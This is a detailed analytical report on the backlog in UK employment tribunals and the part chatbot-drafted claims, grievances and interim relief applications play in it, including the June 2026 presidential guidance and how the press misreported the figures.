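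AI could have had a quicker effect through letters and applications in older cases. A worker who filed a two-page claim in 2023 could have started using a chatbot in 2025 to answer the employer's solicitor, object to orders and ask the judge to reconsider decisions. Walker's report on correspondence and the growth in interim relief applications both make this plausible.

There are other explanations for slow closures, and some have better support. DAC Beachcroft blamed lengthy AI-assisted submissions for longer hearings, but the same briefing said that tribunals often cancelled hearings for lack of judges and that delays at Acas made settlement less likely. Danielle Parsons, a partner at Irwin Mitchell, said AI was not the primary cause of delays that "pre-date the widespread use of generative AI". Tribunals were indeed closing fewer claims than they received before many workers had access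 to a chatbot.

The American results are mixed. Shah and Levy found that self-represented cases were not ending faster than before, so courts had to handle more cases and more activity within them. Cohen-Sasson found that AI-flagged complaints tended to end at an earlier stage than other complaints from people without lawyers. Judges dismissed 61% of the flagged complaints, compared with 54% of the others. The flagged complaints did not win more often.

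This does not prove that using AI harms a case. People with weaker cases may rely on chatbots more, and detectors are most likely to catch unedited drafts. Levy told MLex that litigants without a lawyer still very rarely won, and that it was unclear whether access to justice was really improving. Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* is more hopeful and suggests, based on Shah and Levy's data, that AI might be helping people reach court without a lawyer.

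The same draft might take up more of a British tribunal's time than an American court's. American federal judges can dismiss a poorly pleaded complaint early, on the written filings alone. British employment judges strike out claims sparingly, and discrimination cases often depend on evidence that a judge has to hear. A weak 14-page claim that an American judge would dismiss in a few months could wait years for a hearing in London South.

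The gap between new and closed claims widened in 2025/26. Even if AI caused the whole fall in closures, it would account for only a fifth of that widening.

### The data that would settle the question

The official statistics don't cover AI use, and they don't currently cover representation. But the tribunals hold the claim forms, and researchers could learn a lot from a sample of them.

They could take 400 forms and their attachments at random from each year since 2019, with the names removed. For each form they would count the words, the complaints and the separate allegations, then run an AI detector on the text. Forms from before November 2022 would show how often the detector gives false alarms. If about 18% of a year's sample contained AI text, as in the American complaints, the true share would probably be within four percentage points of that. Comparing claims from people with and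 without representatives would help separate the effect of chatbots from changes that affected everyone.

Asking about AI use on the claim form would be cheaper but less reliable. Some workers would worry that a truthful answer might be held against them, and others would not know whether checking a deadline with a chatbot counts as using AI.

Neither method would show how many claims exist only because of AI. Acas could estimate this by asking a sample of the people who contact it how they found out that they might have a claim, what help they had, and whether they would have gone ahead without a chatbot. People are not very good at answering the last question, but even rough answers would be better than the current guesses.

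To find out whether AI slows cases down, the tribunals would need to follow claims from the day they arrive. Looking only at closed cases is misleading, because any claim filed in March 2026 and closed by December was a quick one, so recent claims will always seem to finish faster than old ones. Shah and Levy dealt with this by comparing cases over the same fixed period after filing. The ministry could do the same by publishing the share of each month's claims that close within a year, with separate figures for open-track cases and for people without representatives. Judges could also log the hours they spend on a sample of cases, including time in chambers.

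Sampling of the forms should begin soon, because once the main changes in the Employment Rights Act 2025 are in force, it will be harder to tell whether a rise in claims comes from chatbots or from the new law.

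## June 2026: judges restrict emergency applications after a surge linked to AI

On 22 June 2026 the tribunals' two presidents, Clarke and Walker, issued joint guidance on interim relief, the emergency order that can keep a dismissed worker on the payroll. Judges must consider the guidance but need not follow it. In Employment Tribunals' *Presidential Guidance Applications for interim relief*, the presidents wrote that tribunals across Great Britain used to receive "perhaps 20 such applications a year", but that now "most offices are receiving a similar number each month". Most of the increase was in whistleblowing cases, and the applications often showed signs of AI. This is the only increase linked to AI for which the tribunals' leaders have given even a rough number.

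### Who can apply, and how quickly

Parliament created interim relief in 1975 to protect trade union organisers, according to Penningtons Manches Cooper's *Interim relief*. An employer could sack the workers leading a campaign, and by the time a tribunal awarded them compensation 18 months later, the campaign would be over. Interim relief could keep them on the payroll, which made that tactic less useful. A 1998 Act extended the remedy to whistleblowers, but applications stayed rare for another two decades.

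A worker can apply only if she claims her employer dismissed her for one of a few reasons, most commonly whistleblowing. The others include union membership or activities, some cases of blacklisting, and work as a health and safety representative, a pension fund trustee or an employee representative in redundancy talks. Someone who complains only of ordinary unfair dismissal or discrimination cannot apply.

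The tribunal must receive the claim form within the seven days after the dismissal takes effect, and it cannot extend this limit. If the care worker's dismissal took effect on Monday 1 June, she would have until the end of Monday 8 June. For most other claims, she would have about three months.

Because there is so little time, she can apply without first going through early conciliation at Acas. She ticks a box on the claim form to say that she is exempt. The presidents warn that ticking the box is not itself an application for interim relief. If the form does not also contain a valid application, the exemption does not apply and the tribunal will reject the claim. She will probably find out after the seven days have passed.

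The exemption also covers only her unfair dismissal complaint. Her 14-page chatbot-written draft included eight complaints, six of them about discrimination or mistreatment other than dismissal. If she had no Acas certificate, the tribunal would reject all six, including the one about reasonable adjustments, which might have been sound. She could get a certificate before filing, but she would have to do so within the same seven days. Otherwise she would need to bring those complaints separately.

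### What a tribunal can order

If her application succeeds, the judge asks the care home whether it will take her back until the final hearing. If the home agrees to give her back her old job, she returns to work. If it offers only an equivalent job on terms that are no worse, she has to take it unless she has reasonable grounds to refuse.

If neither option works, or the employer does not attend the hearing, the judge makes a continuation of contract order. The employer must then keep paying her salary and benefits, and she does not have to work. An employer that ignores an order to take her back will face a continuation order and must also pay compensation. Either side can ask the tribunal to change or cancel the order if circumstances change.

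Most employers refuse to take the worker back, according to Penningtons Manches Cooper, so a worker whose application succeeds is usually paid without working. The employer cannot recover the money, even if it wins the case.

An order is therefore worth more the longer the tribunal takes to hear the claim, so delays can justify an application that was hardly worth making when tribunals were quick. The care worker earned £24,000 a year. If she waited three years for a hearing, the order would be worth £72,000, four times the £18,000 she might realistically win at the end. If the tribunal heard her case in nine months, the order would be worth £18,000.

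### A "pretty good chance of success"

The law allows interim relief if the claimant is "likely" to win. Since a 1978 ruling, judges have taken this to mean a "pretty good chance of success", which the presidents describe as "something nearer to certainty than mere probability". The test is strict because an employer that loses the application has to pay the worker for months or years before anyone has tested her evidence.

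Suppose the care worker emailed her manager to say that two carers had looked after 30 residents on a night shift, when the home's own plan required four. This would help her claim because she disclosed information, whereas "staffing here is a disgrace" would have been a bare allegation. She could also reasonably believe that the information showed a danger to health and safety, and that telling her manager was in the public interest because it affected the residents.

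The home says it dismissed her for repeated lateness, and it has two written warnings to show the judge. If it also says that she was self-employed and walked out before anyone dismissed her, she now has four things to prove. The percentages below are invented, and each is her chance of proving that point if she has proved the ones above it.

| What she has to prove | Chance on this point | Chance of getting this far |
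|---|---|---|
| She was an employee | 80% | 80% |
| The home dismissed her | 80% | 64% |
| Her email was a protected disclosure | 90% | 58% |
| The email was the main reason for the dismissal | 70% | 40% |

She is more likely than not to win each point, but she has only a 40% chance of winning them all. If the home accepted that she was an employee and that it had dismissed her, her chance would rise to 63%. That would be enough at a final hearing, where she needs only to be more likely right than wrong, but probably not for interim relief. A judge would not do this sum, but the presidents likewise warn that each extra hurdle makes an application harder to win.

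An email in which her manager told a colleague to get rid of her before she called the inspectors would strengthen her application, because it would be clear evidence that lateness was not the real reason for her dismissal. Adding more disclosures probably would not help. The presidents say that when a claimant relies on many disclosures, it can be hard to link any one of them to the dismissal, and that strong cases are usually easy to explain. A chatbot that turns one email into ten protected disclosures could therefore weaken her application.

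Seven weeks after the guidance took effect, an Employment Appeal Tribunal judge endorsed its warning about employers with an apparently good reason for a dismissal, but also limited how easily tribunals can reject applications. The case, *Duffy v BXTR 3 LTD t/a House of Gods* (2026), concerned Brandon Duffy, who had worked at a hotel business for about two weeks when, he says, he told his manager that fire escape doors had been left open. The hotel dismissed him three days later. It denies that he made any disclosure and says it had already decided to dismiss him because he was not going to meet its standards.

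A Glasgow tribunal refused Duffy interim relief because the two sides disagreed about these facts. The appeal judge ruled that a disagreement was not enough to justify refusal. The tribunal should have quickly assessed who was likely to win from the available evidence, including a recording of Duffy talking to managers after his dismissal. The judge sent the application back to the same tribunal. If the first decision had been right, an employer could have defeated almost any application by disputing the facts. *Existence of factual dispute not of itself determinative of interim relief application* (Meyer and Loxley, 2026) advises employers to bring documents from the time that support their account of when and why they dismissed the worker.

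Duffy, who represented himself, won his appeal on 10 August. His full hearing was due to start on 7 September, according to Solicitors Journal's *Duffy v House of Gods*, so the emergency application meant to protect him while he waited had taken almost as long as the claim itself.

Nobody has published a success rate for interim relief. The presidents say only that most applications fail and that the rate "remains low". The barrister Joseph England estimated that about a quarter of whistleblowing claims that reach trial succeed (England, 2023, *Only 3% of whistleblowing claims are successful at hearing*). His estimate covers trials rather than interim relief, and about two-thirds of whistleblowing claims settle first, possibly including many of the strongest. Still, if only one in four succeeds on full evidence, few claimants are likely to show that they are almost certain to win a couple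 of weeks after losing their jobs.

### A twelvefold or a hundredfold rise

News reports and law firms interpreted the presidents' two sentences about numbers very differently. The Law Gazette reported that applications across Britain had risen from about 20 a year to about 20 a month, which would be a twelvefold increase. Scottish Legal News reported an increase of more than 100-fold.

The difference depends on whether 20 a month is a national figure or a figure for each office. The presidents wrote that "most offices" were receiving that many, so the larger increase fits their words better. 42BR Barristers' *Judges warn that AI-generated claims for interim relief are clogging up the...* (2026) and 5 Essex Chambers' *Interim Relief Applications* (2026) also treat it as a figure for each office.

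The presidents did not say how many offices there are. England and Wales has ten tribunal regions, according to Employment Tribunals (England & Wales), and counting Scotland as one makes 11. The table shows the total if different numbers of these offices each received 20 applications a month. It leaves out applications at the remaining offices.

| Reading | Before, per year | Now, per year | Increase |
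|---|---|---|---|
| 20 a month across Britain | 20 | 240 | 12-fold |
| 20 a month at six of 11 offices | 20 | 1,440 | 72-fold |
| 20 a month at nine of 11 offices | 20 | 2,160 | 108-fold |
| 20 a month at all 11 offices | 20 | 2,640 | 132-fold |

"Most offices" could mean as few as six, so "more than 100-fold" is possible but goes further than the guidance. It would take nine offices at the full rate to reach 100-fold. The total would be higher if the presidents were counting individual tribunal buildings, since some regions have several.

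Other law firms changed the starting figure. Freeths' *Employment Tribunal statistics* gives it as 20 a year at each tribunal, which brings the increase back to twelvefold. Baker McKenzie put it at 20 a month nationally, which would make the increase between sixfold and elevenfold. Both differ from the text, which gives the old figure as 20 a year for the whole of Great Britain.

Separate evidence from a month before the guidance also supports reading the Law Gazette's figure of 20 applications a month as one for an office rather than the whole country. HCR Law's *Rare to routine* (2026) reports that applications in some regions had risen from about one a month to between two and four a week, or roughly nine to 17 a month. Two regions at the top of that range would together receive more than 20 a month.

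But the same figures cast doubt on the presidents' old total of 20 applications a year. Two regions receiving one application a month each would together have had 24. Published interim relief decisions have also only about trebled since 2023, by Penningtons Manches Cooper's count. That count leaves out applications settled before a hearing, and the latest decisions take time to appear. Even so, a threefold rise in decisions is hard to reconcile with a hundredfold rise in applications unless the old total was well above 20.

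The presidents wrote "perhaps 20", and the multiple depends heavily on that guess. If tribunals had been receiving 60 applications a year, a rise to 2,160 would be 36-fold. The current number is more useful than the multiple. On the office reading, it is probably about 1,400 to 2,600 a year, or 3% to 5% of the single claims tribunals received in 2025/26.

### Why these applications displace other hearings

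The law requires a tribunal to decide an interim relief application as soon as practicable, after giving the employer at least seven days' notice. The tribunal can postpone the hearing only in special circumstances, such as illness or a failure to send the employer the papers. With no spare judges, it has to postpone or delay other hearings to make room, and the presidents say this often happens.

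The hearings are quick by the tribunals' standards, but do not always take place within days. In Employment Tribunals' *Ms P Halstead vs 6ix Process Design Limited* (2026), a Bristol judge heard the application three weeks after the claimant filed it. In Employment Tribunals' *Mr KH Arroud v OCS Security Ltd* (2025), the claimant filed in London in June 2025, and the judge refused the application nearly 11 weeks later, in September. Both waits were still far shorter than for an ordinary claim in London South that must wait until 2029.

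A worker with a two-day wages case may lose her hearing date to an interim relief application that is likely to fail. Her case then stays in the backlog longer. As waits grow, an order that pays a claimant until the final hearing becomes more valuable, which can encourage more applications.

### Three hours, by video

The presidents restricted the time and paperwork that each application can take up. They could not change the legal test or the seven-day limit, which come from legislation and past rulings, so the Law Gazette's report that judges should be "stricter" about granting interim relief is a little misleading.

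By default, one employment judge now hears the application by video, without lay members, in no more than three hours. The judge spends:

- one hour reading the documents
- 30 minutes listening to each side
- one hour reaching a decision and explaining it aloud

A judge can allow more time only in exceptional circumstances. Judges very rarely hear witnesses, because they are forming a quick view of how the case looks on paper rather than deciding what happened. They sometimes do this before the employer has filed its response.

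Judges will also limit the number of pages in the file and words in witness statements and legal arguments. The presidents did not set specific limits, so each judge can choose them to suit the case. If a claimant sends too much, the judge will ask both sides to pick their most important documents and will consider only those. For the care worker, these would be her email about staffing, her dismissal letter and perhaps the two warnings for lateness.

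Such a limit is hard to avoid in a three-hour hearing, because a judge with an hour to read a 300-page file would have 12 seconds for each page. The limit also makes a long AI draft much less useful. The care worker could still submit 14 pages of argument if the judge's limit allowed it, but she would have only half an hour to explain them, and the judge might never read as far as her best point.

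An office that receives 20 applications a month would need 60 hours of judges' time to hear them. If a judge can hear two a day, they would take ten days a month, about half of one full-time judge's working time. The office could otherwise use those days for two five-day discrimination hearings or ten one-day hearings about wages.

At this rate, six to 11 offices across the country would need about 720 to 1,320 days a year, or 2% to 4% of the 34,590 sitting days the government is funding in 2026/27. Some applicants will withdraw or settle before the hearing, which would lower the figure. It would rise when either side asks for written reasons, seeks a reconsideration or appeals. The presidents also complain that the parties often argue afterwards over who should pay the costs.

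A count of days understates the disruption. If a judge has to leave a five-day hearing for half a day to deal with an urgent application, the hearing may run out of time, and the parties may wait months for another date to finish it.

### What the presidents said about AI

Clarke and Walker have "no objection in principle" to claimants using AI, but they complain that it often produces legal arguments that are too long and complex, contain irrelevant material and miss the main points. They made litigants responsible for ensuring that their submissions are "concise, relevant and accurate".

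The October 2025 guidance for judges concentrated on accuracy, with warnings about false citations. The new wording also covers length. A claimant who confirms that every case cited in a 40-page argument is genuine has still not done what the presidents ask, because the judge has an hour to read everything. The presidents did not require anyone to declare AI use, and a judge can apply a page limit to any document, whether a person or AI wrote it.

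The presidents did not say what share of applications involved AI or how they recognised it. 5 Essex Chambers says the increase is "presumed" to come largely from AI producing applications at no cost. Penningtons Manches Cooper says AI's part in the rise can only be inferred from practice. It says the other main cause is the backlog, since a claimant facing a four-year wait has a strong reason to ask for pay in the meantime. HCR Law adds that social media and news coverage have made employees more aware of their rights.

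Long waits give claimants a reason to apply for interim relief, but a newly dismissed worker has only seven days to learn that it exists and apply. Until recently it was so rare that few employment lawyers had heard of it, according to *A Practical Guide to Interim Relief in the Employment Tribunal*, 42BR Barristers' announcement of the first book on the subject. The care worker would have been unlikely to come across it on her own in a week. A chatbot can mention it the evening she loses her job and write the application straight away.

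AI is therefore a more convincing explanation for this surge than for the rise in claims as a whole. AI and the long waits for final hearings also reinforce each other. People who learned about interim relief from a chatbot would have found it less attractive if final hearings were six months away, and the waits alone would have had little effect on people who had never heard of the remedy.

Chatbots seem better at telling people about the remedy than at telling them whether they qualify for it. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard says claimants can now easily find out which remedies are available but have a more limited understanding of the legal tests. Telling a worker she has a "pretty good chance" makes this worse, because she will naturally think her case is strong.

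### How lawyers responded

Lawyers who act for employers mostly liked the guidance. Howard Kennedy's *Interim relief and whistleblowing* says HR teams and in-house lawyers will welcome it. Employers get as little as seven days' notice of a hearing. Because they have to send in their evidence beforehand, they may have only three or four days to prepare, according to Addleshaw Goddard.

This gives claimants a reason to apply even when they expect to lose. Mondaq's *Interim Relief On The Rise* (2026) notes that an application forces the employer to deal with the case before it has had much time to investigate. Some employers may prefer to settle. A claimant can also withdraw the application at any time without affecting the rest of her unfair dismissal complaint, so applying carries little risk. The main risk is a costs order if the judge thinks she behaved unreasonably.

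The remedy can still be worth a great deal, though, to a whistleblower with strong evidence. The whistleblowing charity Protect calls it "difficult to win but very valuable" in *Interim Relief*, because the full hearing will probably be more than a year after the dismissal. The three-hour limit may even help such a person, since a judge can assess a short file with one clear email more quickly than a long one. HCR Law, which defends employers, suggests that many other claimants would do better to skip the application and explain in plain English what they are unhappy about, why, and who is responsible.

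Several law firms doubted that the guidance would reduce the number of applications. Baker McKenzie expected the number to keep rising, because applying still offers a tactical advantage while final hearings are years away. Penningtons Manches Cooper thought the outcome might depend on whether AI tools start to give different advice. Many of the people the presidents most want to reach may never read the document, and will learn how hard the test is to meet only if their chatbot retrieves the guidance and includes the warning in its answer.

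Freeths argued that even a large fall in applications would not reduce the backlog much, because tribunals received 50,000 single claims in a year. The estimate of 2% to 4% of sitting days supports this. A worker who doesn't apply for interim relief can still bring her whistleblowing claim, which joins the open track and waits for a full hearing. The tribunal saves three hours of a judge's time and avoids moving someone else's hearing, but it still has the same number of claims to decide.

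### No sign of a fall by October

By early December 2026, no one had published a count of applications made since the guidance took effect. The Ministry of Justice's latest quarterly statistics ran only to the end of June, little more than a week after the guidance was issued.

Lawyers were still describing a surge in the autumn. The Mondaq article, dated 10 September, said applications were rising sharply, although its figures came from the June guidance. On 7 October, 42BR Barristers introduced a *FortyTwo Talks* podcast by asking why so many "hopeless applications" were clogging up the tribunal. These accounts suggest the problem persisted, but the lawyers could easily have missed a modest fall. The tribunals could settle the matter by publishing how many applications they receive each month and how many succeed.

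## August 2026: the headlines, and what delay and long documents cost each side

News outlets reported on the backlog in August 2026, several weeks after the presidents issued their guidance, and some headlines tied it to AI. International Business Times UK ran its story on 9 August under a subheading that began "Artificial intelligence drives surge in tribunal cases". Scottish Legal News blamed AI submissions for the 39% rise in claims. The Irish Legal News headline mentioned only the growing complexity of claims, which is what the judges had described.

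### Where the stories came from

The legal press did little reporting of its own. Irish Legal News credited The Times for Jessica Bass's remark about "kitchen sink" claims and The Economist for the 282-page grievance. Scottish Legal News carried the same remark, so it was probably also working from the Times article. The law firm didlaw, which acts for employees, wrote in *Is it a good idea to use AI to bring a case* (2026) that the reporter, George Odling, based the article on the minutes of the March user group meeting. Most of the facts in these stories come from three official documents: those minutes, the June statistics and the June guidance on interim relief. Agreement among several outlets is therefore not much stronger evidence than a single report.

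The Financial Times had earlier covered employees' use of AI to write workplace complaints, in an article by Emma Jacobs that the Australian Financial Review carried on 24 February. The law firms Spire Solicitors and BTO later described Financial Times reporting on a grievance of about 1,000 pages, and BTO's account was online by late July. This coverage may have prompted other outlets to look at the tribunals, but the February article cannot be the source of the 39% or the 64,000, because the Ministry of Justice had not yet published either figure.

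### How accurate the reports were

The most serious mistake was to give AI as the cause of the 39% rise. The judges' remarks were about complexity, but next to the ministry's figure in a short news story they read like an explanation of it. Didlaw, summarising the Times article on 25 August, said the March minutes reported a 39% rise "because of the surge in AI-generated submissions". The minutes cannot contain that figure because, according to the law firm Blake Morgan, the ministry published it on 11 June, three months after the meeting.

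The Economist made a similar leap. Its article, which Infobae published in Spanish on 24 September as *La tragedia de los bienes comunes, edición IA* (2026), presents the 39% rise as the first evidence of the impact of a flood of technology. The law firm Thorntons was more careful. It had seen more claimants using AI to assess and draft their claims, but noted that there was no statistical evidence that this had contributed to the rise.

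The judges' guidance came out on 22 June, 11 days after the statistics, but International Business Times UK wrote that the 64,000 figure was released alongside it. The error matters a little because it makes the size of the backlog look like part of the judges' case about AI, when their guidance was about interim relief.

The same story understated the growth by starting from the ministry's original count of 45,000 instead of the revised one of about 41,000. Another possible origin for the 45,000 is the separate HMCTS series, which includes lead cases. Cueto (2026), in *Employment tribunal backlog hits record high*, gave that series' figure for January 2025 as 45,751.

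The Economist assumed that all 12 regional offices were receiving 20 interim relief applications a month, although the presidents wrote only of "most offices". That would make 2,880 a year, or 144 times the old total. The Spanish version gives the increase as more than 100%, presumably a mistranslation of "hundredfold", since a 100% increase is only a doubling.

Loose use of the term "multiple claims" also caused confusion. Rob McKellar of Peninsula, which sells advice to employers, said he had seen a significant increase in "multiple claims" by people representing themselves with AI, according to GPA's *[UK] More than half a million employment tribunal cases still await resolution* (2026). Officially, multiple claims are group claims, and these fell by 40% in 2025/26. McKellar probably meant that individuals were bringing several complaints each, which would fit what judges had said.

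The reports were right that tribunals had 64,000 open single claims, that new claims had risen by 39%, and that judges believe AI is making cases more complex. The full Scottish Legal News article also gave a better account than its headline, because it quoted Danielle Parsons of Irwin Mitchell, who said AI was not the primary cause of the delays.

### What waiting costs claimants

Fudia Smartt, an employment partner at the law firm Spencer West, has a case in which the employer dismissed the worker in 2024 and a final hearing is unlikely before 2028. By the time such cases are heard, she said, many key witnesses have left the employer and memories have faded (Spencer West). The average claim, including those that settle, took nearly three months longer to close than a year earlier, according to Solicitors Journal's *Employment tribunal backlog reaches crisis point*. That figure comes from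 ARAG, which sells legal expenses insurance and so gains when people worry about the cost of a dispute, but ARAG based it on HMCTS data.

Delay damages some complaints much more than others. The care worker's email about unsafe staffing will read the same in 2029 as on the day she sent it. But if no one wrote down her manager's three remarks about her back, the tribunal will have to rely on what she, the manager and any colleagues remember, and the colleagues may have moved to other jobs. A dated note of each remark, written now and naming anyone who heard it, would help her more than another ten pages of legal argument.

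A claimant has to try to limit her losses by looking for work. The care worker found a similar job after four months, so her lost pay stays at £8,000 whether the hearing is in 2027 or 2030. Karen Jackson, who runs didlaw, argued that a claim three or four years from a hearing is likely to be worth pursuing only for someone who cannot work again or has had to take a much worse-paid job. Jackson's clients pay fees, and her advice is about money. A worker who wants a tribunal to find that her employer discriminated against her may still think the claim worthwhile.

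The wait also weakens her position in negotiations. Suppose she has a 60% chance of winning £18,000, which makes her claim worth £10,800 on average, and the care home offers £6,000. She would have good reason to refuse if the hearing were six months away, but if it were three years away and she had rent to pay, she might accept. The home would then save £4,800 on average, plus the cost of a hearing. A worker with savings can hold out for longer. Smartt expects the poorest employees to suffer most from the delays.

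Far more cases end in negotiation or withdrawal than in a judgment. Thomson Reuters reports that only 8% reach a final hearing, but this figure may be unreliable, because the same article says the open caseload grew by 244% in a year, several times the official rate. Even if the true share is two or three times higher, the delay will affect most claimants mainly through the settlement offers they get and the years they spend with an unresolved dispute.

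No one has published a count of workers who drop sound claims because of the wait. One would be hard to produce because a withdrawal form does not show whether the worker lost patience, ran out of money or realised she would lose. Most of the struck-out claims in the data described earlier belonged to people who had stopped engaging with the tribunal, and a longer wait gives people more time to give up.

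Smartt also expects more employees to sue while still working for the employer, which lawyers call "suing while standing". They would have an income during the wait, but they would spend those years working for the people they were suing, and any new dispute could lead to another claim.

### Sound claims inside long documents, and behind them

Jackson wrote that AI is "not fit for purpose" for employment law advice, though she is sure it will give sound advice in time. Her main concern is that people take what a chatbot tells them as fact. She also objects that while a lawyer goes through everything the client has and picks the strongest points, a chatbot tends to keep them all, so a "decent, winnable claim" can disappear under overly complex language.

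She gave the example of an employer that ignores a data subject access request, a worker's formal request for the personal information her employer holds about her. This does not give the worker a claim in the employment tribunal, though some people who contact didlaw believe it does. It may be worth mentioning in a witness statement as evidence of the employer's attitude. A worker who adds the ignored request to her claim form gives the other side something to attack and makes her good points harder to find.

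Jackson sells the kind of advice that chatbots threaten to replace, and she expected readers to say so. Her criticism of the documents is still convincing, because judges, who have nothing to sell, make it too. Her alternative, that anyone with a really good case will find a lawyer to take it on for a share of the award, is less convincing. didlaw itself does not accept cases on those terms, because claims now take so long that a small firm cannot carry the cost.

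Lawyers have little financial reason to take a modest claim. A lawyer who took a third of the care worker's £18,000 would earn £6,000 if she won, perhaps three years after starting work, and nothing if she lost. Delay may therefore be pushing workers with good but modest claims towards chatbots, and if the chatbots' drafts are long, they add to the delay.

Long claims also delay other workers in the queue. The Economist called this a tragedy of the commons, after the village pasture that farmers share for free. Each farmer gains by adding another cow, but when they all do it the grass runs out. In the tribunals the shared resource is judges' time. In the illustrative figures for the care worker, her 14-page draft took 15 more hours of a judge's time than a two-page version would have, if the case went to a decision. A judge could have heard two people's claims for unpaid wages in that time.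 The care worker has no reason to think of those people when she decides whether to delete a paragraph.

The comparison with a pasture has limits. A pasture cannot easily grow, but the government decides how many judges to recruit and how many sitting days to fund. Tribunals were also falling behind before chatbots became common. And the comparison leaves out workers with sound claims who would not have reached a tribunal without a chatbot, and who are better off waiting a long time for a hearing than not getting one.

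### What a long claim costs an employer

An employer has to pay someone to read a claim before it knows how weak the claim is. On the earlier illustrative figures, a solicitor needs six hours to answer a two-page claim and 18 hours to answer a 14-page one. At £250 an hour, the short claim costs £1,500 to answer and the long one £4,500, before anyone has prepared a witness statement. A large company may barely notice the difference, but a care home with 20 residents will, and its manager also has to spend hours with the solicitor going through what happened on each date.

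Ella Bond, a senior solicitor at the law firm Harper James, said long, inaccurate AI-written claims raise legal costs and take up management and HR time, and that even a claim without merit can damage an employer's reputation once it becomes public. She thought employers would have to weigh the cost of defending speculative claims against settling early (HRreview). She advised getting legal help early, a service her firm sells.

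Such settlements can save an employer money. Suppose a former cook at the care home brings a discrimination claim that has a one in ten chance of winning £18,000. The award would cost the home £1,800 on average. Defending the claim to a final hearing might cost another £20,000 in legal fees, which the home would probably not recover even if it won, because costs orders are exceptional. On paper, any settlement below £21,800 would save it money. In practice it would offer far less, perhaps £3,000, and would do so to avoid the hearing rather than because it had done anything wrong.

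A long document takes up more of a solicitor's time, and every extra hour increases what the home would pay to end the case, even if nothing in the extra pages is true. This happens whether or not the cook intends it. An employer that often settles weak claims may also attract more of them, which is one reason some employers refuse on principle to settle.

AI can also prevent these deals, because a chatbot's inflated valuation of a claim may lead the claimant to refuse a reasonable offer. Both sides then become more entrenched and more likely to end up at a hearing, according to the International Bar Association's *Strategies for managing the use of AI in employee disputes*. So AI may make employers keener to settle and claimants less willing, and it is unclear which effect will be stronger.

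### When delay helps the employer

Some employers benefit from the backlog. Smartt said many were being "far more bullish" with unhappy employees because they knew it would be years before a judge looked at what they had done. An employer that expects to lose can keep its money in the meantime, and the worker may accept less or give up. This is one lawyer's experience rather than a measurement, but it fits the incentives. Employers are also among Smartt's likely clients, so she has little reason to exaggerate conduct that reflects badly on them.

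An employer with a good defence gains much less from delay. If the care home did dismiss the worker for lateness, it needs the manager who gave the two warnings to explain them. By 2029 she may have left and be unwilling to help. The home would also have to keep the claim on its books, hold on to its documents and perhaps pay a new solicitor to learn the case. Harrison called the logjam "grossly unfair on both sides".

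HRreview also reported that one in four HR professionals had held vacancies open or kept underperforming staff because of delays in resolving disputes. It cited only "reports", so we can't judge how sound the finding is. Small employers could plausibly do this if they fear that dismissing a second person will add to the first dispute.

### Grievances written with AI

Many of these disputes begin as a grievance, a formal complaint from an employee to the employer. The employer investigates, usually holds a meeting, gives a decision and allows an appeal. None of this involves a tribunal, and resolving the grievance may prevent a claim.

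Lawyers report that grievances have become much longer. Those that reached the employment lawyer Anna Bond used to be about the length of an email and now run to about 30 pages, according to the February article in the Australian Financial Review. Spire Solicitors' *AI-Assisted Employment Claims* says the 1,000-page grievance in the later Financial Times reporting came with a user guide to help the employer navigate it. At two minutes a page, an HR manager would need about 33 hours to read it, most of a working week. Nobody suggests that this length is typical, but Spire Solicitors estimates more generally that a grievance an HR manager could once assess in an hour may now take days.

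Some of the lawyers quoted by the Financial Times had found apparent AI material in almost every recent case, according to Spire Solicitors. Lawyers see the disputes that escalate, so this does not show how common AI is in ordinary grievances that a manager settles.

Addleshaw Goddard advises that HR teams need to consider and address each point in a grievance, even where it lacks merit. If they miss a genuine complaint on page 19, that failure can become part of a later claim. They don't have to reply to every paragraph, though. BTO's *When ChatGPT writes a grievance* suggests meeting the employee to agree on the main allegations, the dates, the people involved and the outcome she wants, and then investigating on that basis.

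This could work well for the care worker. Suppose in May, while she still had her job, she used a chatbot to write a 12-page grievance about the two shifts her manager had taken away. It accuses the home of harassment, breach of contract and several kinds of discrimination. The owner, who has no HR department, could spend a week answering it, or he could talk to her for an hour and learn that she wants the shifts back and someone to help her lift residents. If he agreed, she might never bring a claim.

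The legal language makes that conversation less likely. A manager who reads that she has committed "unlawful harassment" may call a solicitor before she talks to the employee. Tim Lang, a partner at mfg Solicitors, has seen AI-written grievances exaggerate fairly simple problems, so that employers spend time responding to the wording instead of the problem. He advises them not to be distracted by the terminology (The Global Recruiter's *Experts warn employers over growing use of AI in workplace grievances* (2026)). BTO warns managers not to play down a complaint just because AI seems to have written it, since AI can help people who struggle with English or formal procedures to raise real concerns.

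A grievance can also change which claims a worker can bring later. The care worker's victimisation claim was weak because she had not complained of discrimination before her dismissal. If she had sent the grievance in May and the home had dismissed her for it in June, the claim could have been strong. Chatbots that turn ordinary complaints into allegations of discrimination may therefore give more workers protection against victimisation, and give employers another reason to handle a badly written grievance carefully.

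The International Bar Association points out that an employee who uploads the notes of a grievance meeting to a chatbot may also breach confidentiality under their terms of employment.

### What the employer surveys measured

Three surveys are the main source of figures on AI-written grievances, and each measured something different.

| Published | Sponsor | Sample | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Irwin Mitchell, a law firm | 200 HR professionals | 60% suspected AI in at least one grievance |
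| August 2026 | Unknown | Unknown | More than half reported growing numbers of employees using AI for grievances, complaints and appeals |
| December 2026 | Gallagher, an insurance and risk consulting firm | 501 employers | 33% of those with more bullying, harassment or discrimination disputes named AI-written complaints as a factor |

Irwin Mitchell's *Lawyers Say AI-driven Complaints Raise Unrealistic Hopes, Deepening Workplace Divides* (2025) opens with the statement that 60% of businesses had handled grievances "generated by artificial intelligence", but its detailed results show that 60% of HR managers suspected AI in at least one grievance. Managers may blame AI for a stiff letter that the employee wrote herself, or miss a short, clear one that a chatbot wrote. The survey covered 200 HR managers, so the true figure could be about seven percentage points higher or lower, even if they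 were typical of all HR managers.

BTO later cited "recent research", without naming it, in which around 60% of businesses had received grievances they believed were AI-generated and one in three HR teams had seen AI used in tribunal claims. Both figures match Irwin Mitchell's poll, so the two firms' pages probably count as one piece of evidence.

The August figure is the weakest. The Global Recruiter, a trade magazine for the staffing industry, used it to introduce Lang's advice without citing a survey. "Growing numbers" could describe even a very small increase in employees.

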